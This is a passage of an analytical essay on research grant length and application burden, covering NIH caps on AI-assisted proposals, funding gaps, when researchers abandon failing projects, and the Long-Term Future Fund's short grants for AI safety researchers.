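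Shorter forms do not always help either. Barnett, Graves and colleagues surveyed applicants before and after the Australian council cut the number of fields in its online form (*The impact of a streamlined funding application process on application time*, 2015). Medical Xpress reported in *Grant preparation blowout despite simplified NHMRC process* (2015) that the total time spent on applications rose from 574 working years in 2012 to 614 in 2014, although the same article gives the increase as 67 years, which does not match those totals.

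A smaller Australian funder went much further, with proposals that took about seven days to prepare and decisions within eight weeks, according to *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review*. But its typical award was only about AU$70,000, and in 2012 it funded just 11 of 163 eligible applications. Applicants spent roughly 200 days per AU$100,000 awarded that year and nearly 80 in 2013, compared with about 28 in the council's 2012 competition. A quick application saves time overall only if the odds of winning are reasonable or the grant is large.

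### AI-written proposals and limits on submissions

Language models can reduce the time it takes to write a proposal, but they also make it easier to submit more. If an application takes 15 days instead of 30 but the success rate falls from 20% to 10%, applicants still spend an average of 150 days writing for each grant they win, and reviewers have twice as much to read.

Since September 2025, NIH has accepted no more than six applications a year from each lead investigator and has refused to consider proposals substantially developed by AI (*Apply Responsibly*, 2025). NIH's Federal Register notice (2025) says that few investigators exceed six a year, but cites evidence that AI tools had enabled some to submit more than 40. The cap therefore protects reviewers from extreme cases and leaves most applicants' workload unchanged. It could matter more if grants became shorter, because renewals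 count towards the six.

The ERC's panels used to discuss 50 to 150 proposals at a meeting and now face more than 250, according to *If the ERC is the victim of its own success* in Times Higher Education. In 2026 the ERC proposed making rejected applicants wait longer before reapplying, but withdrew most of the plan after more than 1,000 scientists objected. In ERR News's *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*, former panel member Mari Moora said AI was a major reason for the 60% rise in Starting Grant applications. However, she was judging from the quality of the writing, and the ERC had also made many more people eligible by widening the career window.

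Some funders have tried using AI to reduce the work of reviewing applications. In a UK government-funded cybersecurity competition, AI rejected half of the applications before anyone read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash, the organisers agreed to reassess all of them, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026).

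AI may also make proposals more alike. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far the abstracts of NSF and NIH proposals differed from those of grants the same agency had funded the year before. In a Ukrainian summary of what appears to be this study, Kovalenko (2026) reports that proposals with more AI-generated text were closer to work that had already been funded. This does not show that AI made the ideas less original, because people with conventional ideas may use AI more.

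### One-day applications in AI safety

Applying for short grants need not take much time. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), John Wentworth describes living on grants as an independent AI safety researcher, mainly from the Long-Term Future Fund. Each application took him about a day, and he usually had a decision in about a month. If half of such applications succeed, getting a one-year grant takes an average of two days a year, far less than a five-year academic grant. Wentworth gives no success rate, so the 50% is only an illustration, but even at 10% the applications would take ten days a year. The time spent on applications is therefore a weak argument for longer AI safety grants.

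The day of writing comes after a lot of preparation. Wentworth advises newcomers to read widely, work out a research strategy and explain it in public posts before they apply. He calls the application "a drop in the bucket" by comparison. He left his job in late 2018 and won his first grant about a year later, but he thinks someone with a similar background who knew what they wanted could do it in a few months.

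Public writing helps the fund's managers judge an applicant. In Wentworth's summary of a manager's view, successful applicants usually have an exceptionally clear proposal, a reference from someone the managers trust, or online work that shows they understand the problem. The reference and the online work can be reused for several applications, while much of an academic proposal is useful only once. If a newcomer spends 60 working days preparing and then receives five one-year grants, the preparation averages 12 days per year of funding. Some of that preparation is research they would have done anyway.

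Wentworth is only one applicant, a successful one, and he wrote at a time when he believed the fund had more money than good projects. His account shows that a funder can make applying easy, but not that the typical applicant finds it easy.

### What the formula omits

The formula leaves out the time spent on progress reports and the effect of waiting for a decision. In Herbert, Coveney and colleagues' *The impact of funding deadlines on personal workloads, stress and family relationships* (2014), 93% of 215 Australian researchers said the workload of applying caused them stress, and 87% said proposals took priority over personal commitments. The respondents may not have been typical. A researcher on one-year grants could face these pressures every year. If an application took only one day to write, most of the work would be gone, but researchers would still worry about losing their income.

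However, the formula treats all time spent on proposals as a loss. In Pollitt and colleagues' survey, about 80% of applicants said applying had helped refine their thinking, and 85% said it had helped them find collaborators. These benefits are probably smaller when someone applies to continue the same work for the third year running.

### When the money stops between grants

NIH sometimes takes so long to renew an R01 grant that the old money runs out first. In *Science, interrupted*, Tham (2023) used payment records from 31 US universities to compare laboratories that had a funding gap of more than 30 days with those whose grants NIH renewed on time. In laboratories with only one R01, a gap cut total spending by about half over 16 months, and by more than 90% in the worst month. Laboratories with several R01s kept their spending stable. The data were too imprecise to show whether gaps reduced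 the number of papers.

Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied what happened to laboratory staff when funding lapsed. This observational study covers only R01s that expired between 2005 and 2018 and that NIH eventually renewed, so reviewers had judged all of the work worth continuing. About a fifth of the grants had a gap of more than 30 days, and the median gap was 88 days. Tham and colleagues linked university payrolls to tax records and compared how careers changed in laboratories with and without a gap. The data covered about 4,200 people in laboratories with one R01 and 13,500 in laboratories with several.

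The table shows how much a gap raised the chance that someone had no US earnings in a given year, averaged over the next five years.

| Staff | Effect of a gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One R01: everyone | +3.0 |
| One R01: postdocs and graduate students | +6.1 |
| One R01: other staff | +2.6 |
| One R01: faculty | +0.3 |
| Several R01s: everyone | −0.9 |

The estimates for faculty and for laboratories with several R01s are indistinguishable from zero. Many staff leave when a grant ends, even without a funding gap. In laboratories with one R01 and no gap, the share of people with no US earnings rose from 4.2% just before the grant expired to 12.3% five years later, and a gap increased that rise by more than a third. About half of the additional people without US earnings had left the country, and nearly nine-tenths of the effect came from people who were no longer publishing. Among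 those who kept working in the US, a gap reduced earnings by about 20%.

NIH did not assign the gaps at random, and it may have delayed projects it considered weaker. But the two groups of laboratories were similar beforehand, and the results hardly changed when Tham and colleagues adjusted for how often each laboratory had to resubmit its application. Laboratories with several grants showed no effect, which also suggests that the shortage of money was responsible.

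Gaps of 30 to 90 days raised the probability of having no US earnings by 4.5 percentage points, while longer gaps raised it by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. The estimates are too imprecise to show that short gaps do more harm, but they fit the idea that staff leave because nobody can promise them a job, however long the gap turns out to be. One investigator told the researchers about a technician who had moved to another job by the time the money arrived.

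Funding gaps matter for long, difficult projects. If Ruth loses the only technician who can run her three-year experiment, renewed funding three months later will not put the experiment back on schedule. The investigators Tham and colleagues interviewed tried to protect themselves by winning a second R01, but that meant writing more applications.

### Why shorter grants create more gaps

When Congress passed the federal budget late, NIH tended to start new and renewed grants later, but Tham and colleagues found no such delay for grants already under way. Each extra renewal therefore exposes a laboratory to the risk of another delay.

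The table shows how this could affect someone who stays funded for 15 years if each renewal has an independent 20% chance of a gap, which is about the rate for R01s.

| Grant length | Renewals in 15 years | Expected gaps | Chance of at least one gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 | 0.4 | 36% |
| 3 years | 4 | 0.8 | 59% |
| 1 year | 14 | 2.8 | 96% |

Funding gaps could be much less common with a funder that decides quickly. At NIH, money typically arrives 8 to 20 months after a successful first application is submitted. On that timetable, Paul would have to apply to renew a one-year grant by its fourth month at the latest, and possibly before it began. If decisions took a month, he could wait until the tenth month with time to spare.

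Staff can also lose their jobs when a funder cancels a long grant partway through. In a National Postdoctoral Association survey in May 2025, after that year's US grant cancellations, 11% of the 378 respondents said they had lost their jobs (Harvard Medicine, 2025). People who had lost funding were probably more likely to respond.

A funder can also reduce gaps without lengthening grants, by deciding on renewals well before the money runs out. Six months' notice would give staff time to plan, and one university's union contract requires that much warning when funding is uncertain. But on a one-year grant, the funder would have to judge the work after only six months, when it may be too early to tell whether the project is failing.

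## Whether short grants lead researchers to abandon failing work

Supporters of short grants hope that researchers will drop work that is failing. But work can also stop because the funder refuses to renew it, or because the money runs out on work that was going well, as can happen when a renewal is late. Grant records seldom show which of these happened.

### Refusals, interruptions and abandonment

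Short funding cycles lead to more refusals because the funder makes more decisions. With an 80% chance of renewal each spring, Paul has a 59% chance of being refused before he completes five years, while Ruth faces no decision until her five years are over. A refusal does not prove that the work had failed, and it may not end the work, since the researcher can look for another funder.

Short cycles also produce more interruptions, because every renewal can come late. Interruptions do little to end failing work, since NIH eventually renewed every grant in the study of funding gaps by Tham and colleagues. Good Science Project, a US group that advocates science funding reform, suggests that NIH consider more bridge funding, which keeps a laboratory running between grants.

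Renewal records make it hard to tell whether researchers abandoned their work. In the R01 records that Azoulay and Greenblatt studied, 54.8% of cycles ended without a renewal, but that figure includes both rejected applications and cases in which the holder never applied. Riskier cycles were renewed less often, and Franzoni and Veugelers suggest that the difference is too large to come entirely from researchers not seeking renewal, though some holders of risky grants may have chosen to stop. Even a decision not to apply doesn't show that a researcher believed the work had failed, because they may only have expected reviewers to think so.

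Refusals can also drive researchers away from work that isn't failing. Early-career finalists who failed to win ERC grants seem to have cut back on highly novel research, whether or not it was going badly. So although short cycles can be expected to cause more refusals and interruptions, these are not evidence that researchers recognise failure sooner.

### A natural place to stop

When a grant ends, a researcher can stop a project without breaking a promise. A researcher with a one-year grant can finish the year, report the results and propose something else. A researcher who loses faith in a five-year plan after one year would have to disappoint the funder, and any postdoc hired to help, to stop early.

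The rules of project grants can strengthen this effect. According to Good Science Project, researchers need NIH's prior approval to change a grant's specific aims or to switch to a different animal or disease. NIH may well approve the change, but the researcher has to explain in writing why the original plan no longer makes sense, and many would rather wait for the grant to end.

If a project is equally likely to prove hopeless at any point in a grant, a researcher who waits until the grant ends to abandon it will wait half the grant's length on average, or six months for a one-year grant and two and a half years for a five-year one. A researcher with a flexible award doesn't have to wait. Short grants therefore have the clearest advantage over long project grants with fixed plans.

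### The price of admitting failure

Paul's freedom to stop each spring is worth less if he needs the same funder to pay for what he does next. He may then present a failing experiment as a promising one. Let c be his chance of winning the next grant if he does that, h his chance if he reports the failure and proposes new work, and N the number of funded years he could expect after winning. Reporting the failure costs him

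(c − h) × N

expected years of funding. The table gives three invented examples, all with N = 5.

| Situation | c | h | Cost of reporting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul's funder wants to see progress | 70% | 40% | 1.5 years |
| Paul's funder judges the new idea on its merits | 70% | 70% | None |
| Ruth's experiment fails in the first year of her five-year grant | 30% | 50% | A gain of 1 year |

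Paul, on a short grant, will have nothing to show for his new idea by the spring, so admitting that his old experiment failed would hurt his chances of more funding unless the funder accepts failure as a normal result. Ruth, on a five-year grant, still has four years to get results from new work, and by the end of that time she could hardly present the old experiment as promising. If she is free to change course, she has good reason to do it at once. But if her experiment fails in the fifth year instead, she is in much the same position as Paul.

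Admitting failure is riskier for researchers whose jobs depend on grants. Franzoni and Veugelers describe the "soft money" posts common in US universities, whose holders must raise their own salaries. When a grant expires, the university can let the holder go and hire someone else. A researcher in such a post who admits failure at the wrong time could lose their job as well as the project.

Paul could also continue the same work under a new name. If a compound fails to kill tumour cells, he might propose to study why the cells resist it. That may be a sensible next question or a way of continuing an experiment he should have dropped, and a reviewer reading a short proposal cannot easily tell which. It would also be hard to tell from the keyword measures used in studies of published papers, because a relabelled project can look like a change of topic. Researchers on short grants write more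 proposals, so they have more occasions both to relabel their work and to stop it.

A funder can keep its grants the same length and still make it less damaging for researchers to admit that a project has failed. It could tell reviewers to credit a clear negative result, or to judge a new proposal separately from the old project. Franzoni and Veugelers point to communities of entrepreneurs, where people openly discuss what they learned from failed companies, as a model for research.

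### What happens to people who change direction

Researchers may also stay with failing work because moving to something else puts them at a disadvantage. In *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), Hill and colleagues analysed millions of papers and patents. They measured how far each researcher had moved from earlier work by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those the researcher had cited before. The further researchers moved, the less impact their new work tended to have. Franzoni and Veugelers report that this penalty seems to have grown over time.

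Researchers whose work is going badly have more reason to move to a new area, so part of the penalty for moving could reflect who moves rather than the effect of moving. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at outside events that drew researchers into new areas, including the Covid-19 pandemic, and still found a substantial penalty. But the penalty is measured against researchers who stay, many of whom have work worth continuing. A researcher whose work is failing has to compare moving with continuing that work. If continuing offers a 2% chance of an important result and moving offers 5%, moving is the better choice, even if researchers whose work is going well have a 10% chance.

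The penalty for changing discipline appears even among people who have not yet built a career. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), a study of doctoral admissions, found that applicants who wanted to change discipline were less likely to get in. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. The penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone who had published in the new discipline, although the evidence is only suggestive. Part of the penalty may therefore come from evaluators who do not know how to judge a newcomer, a problem that a grant of any length does little to solve.

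Franzoni and Veugelers cite similar evidence from chemistry, a 2015 study by Foster and colleagues. In that study, papers on chemical relationships that nobody had examined before were more likely to have a high impact but also more likely to fail, and the average reward for attempting them was small. A researcher who leaves a failing line for an unexplored one may therefore need to survive another failure.

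### How much it costs to move a scientist

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated how much money it would take to get scientists to change direction. He used applications to NIH competitions that set aside money, typically $2–3 million, for a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours. He examined how the decision to apply depended on the money on offer and on how similar the topic was to the scientist's earlier papers. If scientists pass up a well-funded competition on an unfamiliar topic and enter a poorly funded one close to their own work, Myers can infer how much extra funding they would need to switch.

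The similarity score rests on the topics that two documents share. In simplified form, it is

S = Σ uv/f,

where u and v reflect how often each document uses a topic and f is how common that topic is across all documents. A shared topic that occurs in one document in 10,000 therefore counts for 100 times as much as an equally prominent one that occurs in one in 100.

Myers's online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* illustrates the distance between projects with the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A typical next project would differ from that trial about as much as a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV does. A project one standard deviation closer would be something like a dengue vaccine, also tested in monkeys. Myers estimates that the scientist would need four times as much expected funding to choose the more distant project.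 The abstract of the 2018 working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year.

Myers (2019) reports in *Scientist led or mission oriented* that scientists would expect roughly $4 million to change their research direction by about 30%, a common shift in the data. That is more than NIH pays under any of its usual grants. Money affected who applied, but familiarity with the topic mattered far more. Scientists whose work was in the top 1% for similarity to the topic were especially likely to apply, an effect about 100 times larger than at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

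These prices are probably higher than the amount needed to move someone out of a failing line of research. Most of the scientists in the data had work they wanted to continue, so the money had to make up for leaving it. A scientist whose experiment has just failed gives up less by switching, but still faces practical obstacles. A single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, and expertise in one subject may be of little use in another.

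Changing direction takes up a larger share of a short grant. If a new method takes nine months to learn, a researcher who switches to it at the start of a one-year grant has three months left to use it, while one with four guaranteed years has 39. A researcher on one-year grants may recognise that a line of work has failed and still stick to something close to it, because only familiar work will produce results in time.

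Myers also tested whether a grant changes what scientists study. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of budget limits at NIH unrelated to their work. Winners published more, and their papers moved closer to the topic NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years. The scientists may have finished the new project, or gone back to their old subject once the money ended. A grant of several years did not permanently change what they studied, and a single year of funding seems unlikely to do so.

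Myers found that the more productive scientists tended to pursue the targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost of paying researchers to change topics. He also noted in 2019 that he knew of no grant meant simply to let a laboratory change its focus. Such a grant would give researchers a reason to admit that their current line of research has failed.

### Funders that can stop a project partway

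A funder can stop failing work under a longer grant by reviewing it partway through. NIH's R61/R33 award, for example, has two phases. The R61 phase pays for exploratory work with agreed milestones, and NIH staff then decide whether the results justify the R33 phase, which pays for further development. The researcher does not have to enter a new open competition for the second phase. However, NIH guarantees only the first phase, so the researcher is sure of funding for only part of the project.

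Managers at the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, can quickly end a project that fails to make progress, according to Physics Today's *ARPA-E can't reach the promised land alone*. A manager who follows a project closely is harder to mislead than a panel that reads one report a year. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) identified this active management, and the authority of the staff who carry it out, as defining features of the agency.

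Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used the agency's internal records to study how its managers exercised their power to abandon a project or to shrink or extend its budget or timeline. The managers changed projects often, most of all by altering the timeline, and they responded more strongly to poor performance than to good. They seem to have acted mainly to limit losses rather than to put more money into successes.

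Changing a project's timeline is much less drastic than ending it, so ARPA-E's frequent timeline changes do not mean that it often ended projects. Delays are normal in engineering, and a manager may extend a deadline because the project still looks worthwhile. The study is better evidence that managers act on bad news than that they stop a large share of the projects they fund.

Goldstein and Kearney also found that projects whose budget or timeline the managers had cut were less likely to produce early research outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. The managers may have correctly picked out weak projects, or the cuts themselves may have done damage, for example because a team had bought equipment for experiments it could no longer run. The study is observational, so this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

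The agency's methods may not suit most basic research. An engineer developing a battery can promise a certain storage capacity by a certain date, and a manager can check the result. Franzoni and Veugelers argue that mid-project reviews work best when a team can start small, run quick tests or set clear milestones. They consider such projects the exception in the natural sciences, where much of the work needs expensive equipment and substantial effort from the start.

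The number of projects a funder stops is not enough to judge its reviews. Suppose 40 of 100 projects are hopeless and the funder stops 20. If it chose at random, it would stop eight hopeless projects and 12 good ones on average. If it chose well, it might stop 18 hopeless projects and two good ones.

### Testing whether researchers stop sooner

No study appears to have followed similar projects under short and long grants and recorded when researchers dropped each one. A funder could run such a study by randomly assigning good proposals to either one-year renewable grants or five-year grants, with the same money per year. Researchers in both groups would need the same freedom to change their plans. Otherwise, the study would partly measure the effect of being tied to a project.

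The funder would have to record who ended each line of work and why, so that refusals and interruptions do not count as abandonment. The study would also need to establish when researchers began to doubt the work. An independent team could ask them every few months to estimate its chance of success, and promise not to show the funder their answers. If people on one-year grants privately gave up hope at the same time as those on longer grants but took longer to say so, fear of losing a renewal would be a likely reason.

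The study would need about 290 failing lines of research in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share that researchers drop within a year. If 40% of projects fail, that means roughly 725 projects per group. Several funders could combine their grants to reach that number, provided that each assigned grant lengths at random.

It is harder to find out whether a researcher was right to stop. The funder could pay for another year or two of work on a random sample of the projects abandoned under short and long grants. If very few succeeded in either group, and researchers on short grants had stopped a year sooner, the short grants would have saved money without losing many successful projects. If more of the projects abandoned under short grants succeeded, those researchers had probably given up too early. But a new team might fail where the original one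 would have succeeded, and some work needs more than two extra years. James Allison's research on CTLA-4 took about 16 years to lead to an approved drug.

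## Six- to twelve-month grants in AI safety

Short renewable grants are already normal in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many researchers in the field work outside universities and companies, and a grant of a year or less may be their only income. The Long-Term Future Fund supported many of them until it closed in August 2026, and its reports are a good record of how long these grants last.

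### How long the grants last

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists grants the fund made between January 2022 and April 2023. The fund paid 327 grants in that time, worth about $12.2 million in total, mostly for work on AI. The table sorts the 102 grants whose descriptions give a length, leaving out events, grants measured in hours and a payment for storing data.

| Stated length | Number of grants | Median amount |
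|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 36 | $13,000 |
| 6 months | 29 | $36,000 |
| 7 to 9 months | 6 | $39,000 |
| 12 months | 25 | $80,000 |
| 14 to 25 months | 6 | $98,000 |

The 102 grants had a median length of six months. Over a third were shorter, and only six ran for more than a year. Grants of the two most common lengths paid nearly the same per year, since $36,000 for six months is equivalent to $72,000 a year. By contrast, in the US academic grants that Myers and Tham studied, longer grants paid noticeably more per year.

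The tally probably misses some long grants. Most of the fund's descriptions give no length, and several of the grants with no stated length supported doctorates, which take years. The six grants known to have run for more than a year varied.

| Purpose | Length | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Dissertation on what limits progress in AI research | 25 months | $139,000 |
| Mathematical theory of AI alignment | 2 years | $100,000 |
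| Reducing risks from large AI models | 2 years | $209,501 |
| Support during an AI safety doctorate at Oxford | 2 years | $11,579 |
| Research agenda on AI systems that accept correction | 18 months | $30,000 |
| Reports on how to communicate risk | 14 months | $96,000 |

Doctorates were the most natural exception to short grants, but the Long-Term Future Fund was wary of funding them. In the fund's *May 2021* (2021) report, Adam Gleave explained that most students it would want to support could find money elsewhere, so those who applied tended to be people other funders had rejected. He still recommended $250,000 for one student's doctorate because the student was ineligible for most other funding in the UK.

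Other funding in the field lasts longer, but it goes mainly to organisations and students. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has often funded organisations for about two years at a time. Doctoral students typically get three to five years of support. Independent researchers have had fewer ways to get funding guaranteed for that long.

### A funder with a short horizon of its own

The fund could not easily have promised people several years of money, because it did not have that much itself. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022, donations to the field fell and the fund raised its standards. By its own ratings, the new standard would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. In July 2023 the fund had just under $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the applications that still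 met the standard. Guaranteeing a second year to 25 people at $80,000 each would have committed $2 million, about twice its reserves.

A grantee's chance of renewal therefore depended on donors as well as on the research. If the higher standard had affected everyone evenly, an 80% chance of renewal would have dropped to about 58%. In practice, it affected the people the managers rated lowest, so the drop was smaller for researchers with strong records and larger for newcomers.

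In early 2025, applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund faced a stricter limit. According to comments under the fund's announcement, the application page stated that grants in the next round could not end after 31 August 2025. The fund expected to pay most successful applicants by the end of April, so some might have had only four months to use the money. One person, who managed a project with several grants, asked whether to return any money left in August, and how far to prioritise spending this grant before the others.

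The fund lifted the rule before it took full effect and confirmed that active projects could keep their balances. A sister fund for community projects kept the rule for longer. Someone asked what had caused the restriction, but nobody answered in that discussion. The cut-off applied to every applicant, so it can't have reflected a judgement about how long any particular project needed.

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers gave several reasons for its closure, and short grants were not among them. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its outgoing head explained that few others funded AI safety when the fund began in 2017, but several large programmes had started since. The managers also had other work they considered more valuable. Some of the grants they were keenest on, including grants to individuals and companies, also created legal complications or reputational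 risks for the charity that housed the fund.

About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applications and other projects, much of it through Lightcone Commons, a platform that lets several donors fund projects together. The other $0.9 million or so was for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The old managers did not pass on the fund's name, because they thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Researchers whom those managers trusted, and who had counted on renewals, may now have to persuade people who have never funded them.

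EA Funds, which runs the successor, describes its approach as early-stage, fast and tolerant of failure. It expects most grants to achieve little and a few to succeed greatly. This tolerance applies across the portfolio, whereas Manso's theory requires a promise to keep supporting a person whose first attempt fails. EA Funds set out no renewal policy when it launched the fund.

According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000. A $150,000 grant would support one researcher at $80,000 a year for nearly two years, but EA Funds gives no standard grant length. Much of its argument for the new fund concerns starting organisations. It argues that people who can't get money quickly may choose a doctorate or a secure job instead, and hopes a full-time team will make decisions faster and more reliable.

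### Who should get a longer guarantee

Researchers and grantmakers in AI safety disagree about whether to offer individuals longer grants. Supporters want grants of two to five years for people with a good record. Their main reason is career security, which matters more to a parent with a mortgage than to a recent graduate. They also point out that some researchers have applied every year and never been refused. They argue that guaranteeing these researchers several years of funding would cost little and might keep them in the field more cheaply than higher pay.

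The cost of a guarantee is easy to estimate. Suppose a grant pays $80,000 a year and the funder would renew it with probability p. Promising the second year in advance changes the funder's spending only if it would otherwise have refused, so the expected extra cost is

(1 − p) × $80,000.

| Chance of renewal without a guarantee | Expected cost of guaranteeing a second year |
|---|---|
| 20% | $64,000 |
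| 50% | $40,000 |
| 80% | $16,000 |
| 95% | $4,000 |

A 10% raise would cost $8,000 a year, so the guarantee is cheaper when a researcher's chance of renewal is above 90%. The costs in the table are somewhat too high, because a researcher in an unwanted second year may still do useful work. Some would also return the money. Zhang (2023) confirmed in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* that grantees could return money if their plans changed, and that they sometimes did.

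Opponents reply that a guarantee keeps money from newcomers who might do better. With $300,000, a funder could pay one person for three years or try out three people for a year each. If one newcomer in five proves excellent, three one-year grants will find 0.6 excellent researchers on average, while one three-year grant will find 0.2. This is a reason to avoid long grants for untested people, but not for researchers the funder already knows are excellent.

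Some grantees argue that one successful year makes the next grant likely, because they will have more experience and better contacts. Grantmakers have warned first-time recipients not to rely on this, since many first grants are meant to test whether someone is suited to the work. In the question session that Zhang hosted, one manager said the main expected benefit of many borderline grants was the chance that the person would turn out to be surprisingly good at alignment research, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems do what people intend.

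Both claims can be true, because they describe people at different stages. Suppose a newcomer has a 20% chance of renewing a one-year grant, and anyone who is renewed once has an 85% chance at each later renewal. The newcomer can expect 1 + 0.2/(1 − 0.85), or about 2.3 years of funding. Someone who has just won a first renewal can expect 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7 years. On these numbers, a one-year first grant screens out most newcomers, while an established researcher mostly needs a written commitment to renewals that are already likely.

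More time may also do little for a newcomer who works alone. Gleave set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because he thought it hard to be productive in isolation. He supported a $60,000 grant for a year of work by Adam Shimi, who was moving into alignment from theoretical computer science. His reasons included that Shimi had a doctorate, planned to look for a job at an organisation, and had about an hour a week of informal mentoring from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher.

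Daniel Eth, another manager, raised similar concerns when a researcher was about to receive a third grant. He thought her work was good and saw no sign that it had lost touch with the field. But he warned that independent researchers in general can drift away from the problems that matter to others, get little feedback and struggle to have their work noticed. A three-year stipend would not solve any of these problems by itself. Funders could pair it with a mentor or a place in a research group, but it would then be harder to tell how much the extra time had helped.

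Organisations can offer some of this support along with a salary. Bergal and colleagues acknowledge that the fund's grants came without health insurance, an office or the financial security of a full-time job. The fund's managers often aimed to pay about 70% of what a grantee could earn in industry. Oliver Habryka thought self-employed people should generally receive 20–40% more than employees, to cover costs an employer would otherwise pay. When Joseph Bloom applied for six months' funding to study how one type of AI model works internally, the manager Thomas Larsen encouraged him to apply for jobs at AI safety organisations as well. Larsen recommended the $50,000 grant partly because such jobs were hard to get.

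Grantees' accounts are mixed. One researcher kept a salaried job until the first grant was final, then won renewals well before the money ran out. Another misjudged how scarce funding had become, applied late, was refused, and had to stop safety research for a while. A third gave up grant-funded work largely because it was insecure. These people chose to describe their experiences online, so they may not be typical. Their accounts are also about staying in the field, so they provide little evidence on whether longer grants would have led them to choose riskier research.

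A funder could give researchers more security without committing much more money by replacing one-year grants with a rolling arrangement that either side could end with six months' notice. When one-year grants are renewed at the last moment, the guaranteed time falls steadily from twelve months to none, averaging six. Under the rolling arrangement, it is always six. The funder promises the same amount on average, but the researcher's guarantee is never about to run out. The funder could also end support at any time of year, which might suit it better if a project failed early.

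Some people also argue that yearly applications are useful because they make proposing something new no harder than proposing to continue. A rolling arrangement would remove this prompt to consider new work unless the funder and the researcher agreed to discuss the work regularly.

### Do short grants favour legible work?

Critics suspect that short grants push researchers towards work that is easy to explain to funders, and the debate about security doesn't settle whether they do. If one idea in ten is important enough to pursue, one in ten is easy to explain to a funder, and the two traits are unrelated, only one idea in a hundred has both. A researcher who needs both may settle for a less important idea that is easier to explain.

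The fund's practice gave people some reason to worry. In 2020, its managers explained that they expected strong progress before they would renew a grant. Eth advised the researcher on her third grant to publish more of her unfinished work, so that others could comment on it and learn about it. The advice was sensible, but making unfinished work presentable takes time, and some ideas are harder to present in pieces than others.

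Yet the managers also backed work whose value they found hard to judge. The best-known example is a $35,000 grant to John Wentworth in 2021. He was studying the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many human concepts reflect natural patterns in the world, so an AI system trained on the same world would probably learn similar concepts. If so, it might be easier to make AI systems understand what people want. The research was mostly theoretical, but this grant paid for tools to test the hypothesis.

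Four of the fund's six managers gave the application the highest possible score, the fifth gave it a lower score, and the sixth did not score it. Hubinger, who wrote the report on the grant, found the project exciting but said he would have supported Wentworth even if he had not found it exciting. He argued that researchers who had done good work should have "a sort of tenure", so that they felt free to pursue ideas others found unconvincing. In September 2022 the fund gave Wentworth another $180,000 for a year of research on natural abstractions.

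Alexander Turner's grants are perhaps better evidence, because Habryka, who evaluated the 2023 grant, had long doubted Turner's choice of research directions. The fund gave Turner about $30,000 a year from 2020 to 2022 for research on AI alignment, including why AI systems might seek power. In 2023 it approved $220,000 for a full year's work. But Habryka considered the grants to Turner probably among the best the fund had made in recent years, because Turner's research directions had produced more than he expected. Habryka also thought it especially important to reward work that had shown him to be at least partly wrong.

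Vanessa Kosoy received one of the fund's rare two-year grants for work that even specialists find hard to follow. The $100,000 covered half of her stipend, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, paid the other half. The fund had given her a similar amount in late 2020. Habryka had engaged little with her mathematical theory and found nobody who could explain it to him simply, so he relied on references and on her contributions to other discussions.

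These cases show that a researcher could build a career on short grants without choosing legible projects. But all three had other evidence in their favour. Wentworth had published many articles, and two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought highly of him. Turner had years of results, and people whom Habryka trusted vouched for Kosoy. The managers could accept an obscure project because the person's ability was easier to judge than the project. A newcomer with an equally obscure idea and no references would have had a harder time, whatever the length of the grant.

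The fund's decision process may also have helped unusual projects. In 2023, one manager typically investigated an application and the chair then checked the decision, so an applicant had to convince one or two people, whereas ERC panels usually look for consensus among many. The managers often disagreed about research, and according to Zhang, some projects that excited one of them looked useless to others. Whether an unusual proposal succeeded might have depended on who read it.

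Small grants also made it easier to take a chance on people without a track record. In 2021 the fund gave $2,491 to Marc-Everin Carauleanu, whom none of the managers knew well, to study how altruism evolved in humans and what this might mean for AI. Hubinger called the grant somewhat speculative and said the small amount had lowered the bar. He also liked the idea and was impressed after talking to Carauleanu. If the fund had offered only two-year grants, it might well have turned him down. This fits Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's argument that a funder who can stop early will fund more radical projects.

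One reason Habryka gave for paying less than industry was to deter people who expected little supervision on a grant and thought they could get by without much legible progress. His concern suggests that not every grantee felt strong pressure to show results.

The published cases still can't settle the question, because they describe proposals the fund had accepted. They leave out people who never applied, or who replaced an ambitious plan with a safer one before applying. Pressure to be legible would have affected these people most. Hubinger's "tenure" also came without a contract. It lasted only as long as the fund's managers agreed with it and had money to spend, and those managers have now left the fund.

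### What past grantees achieved

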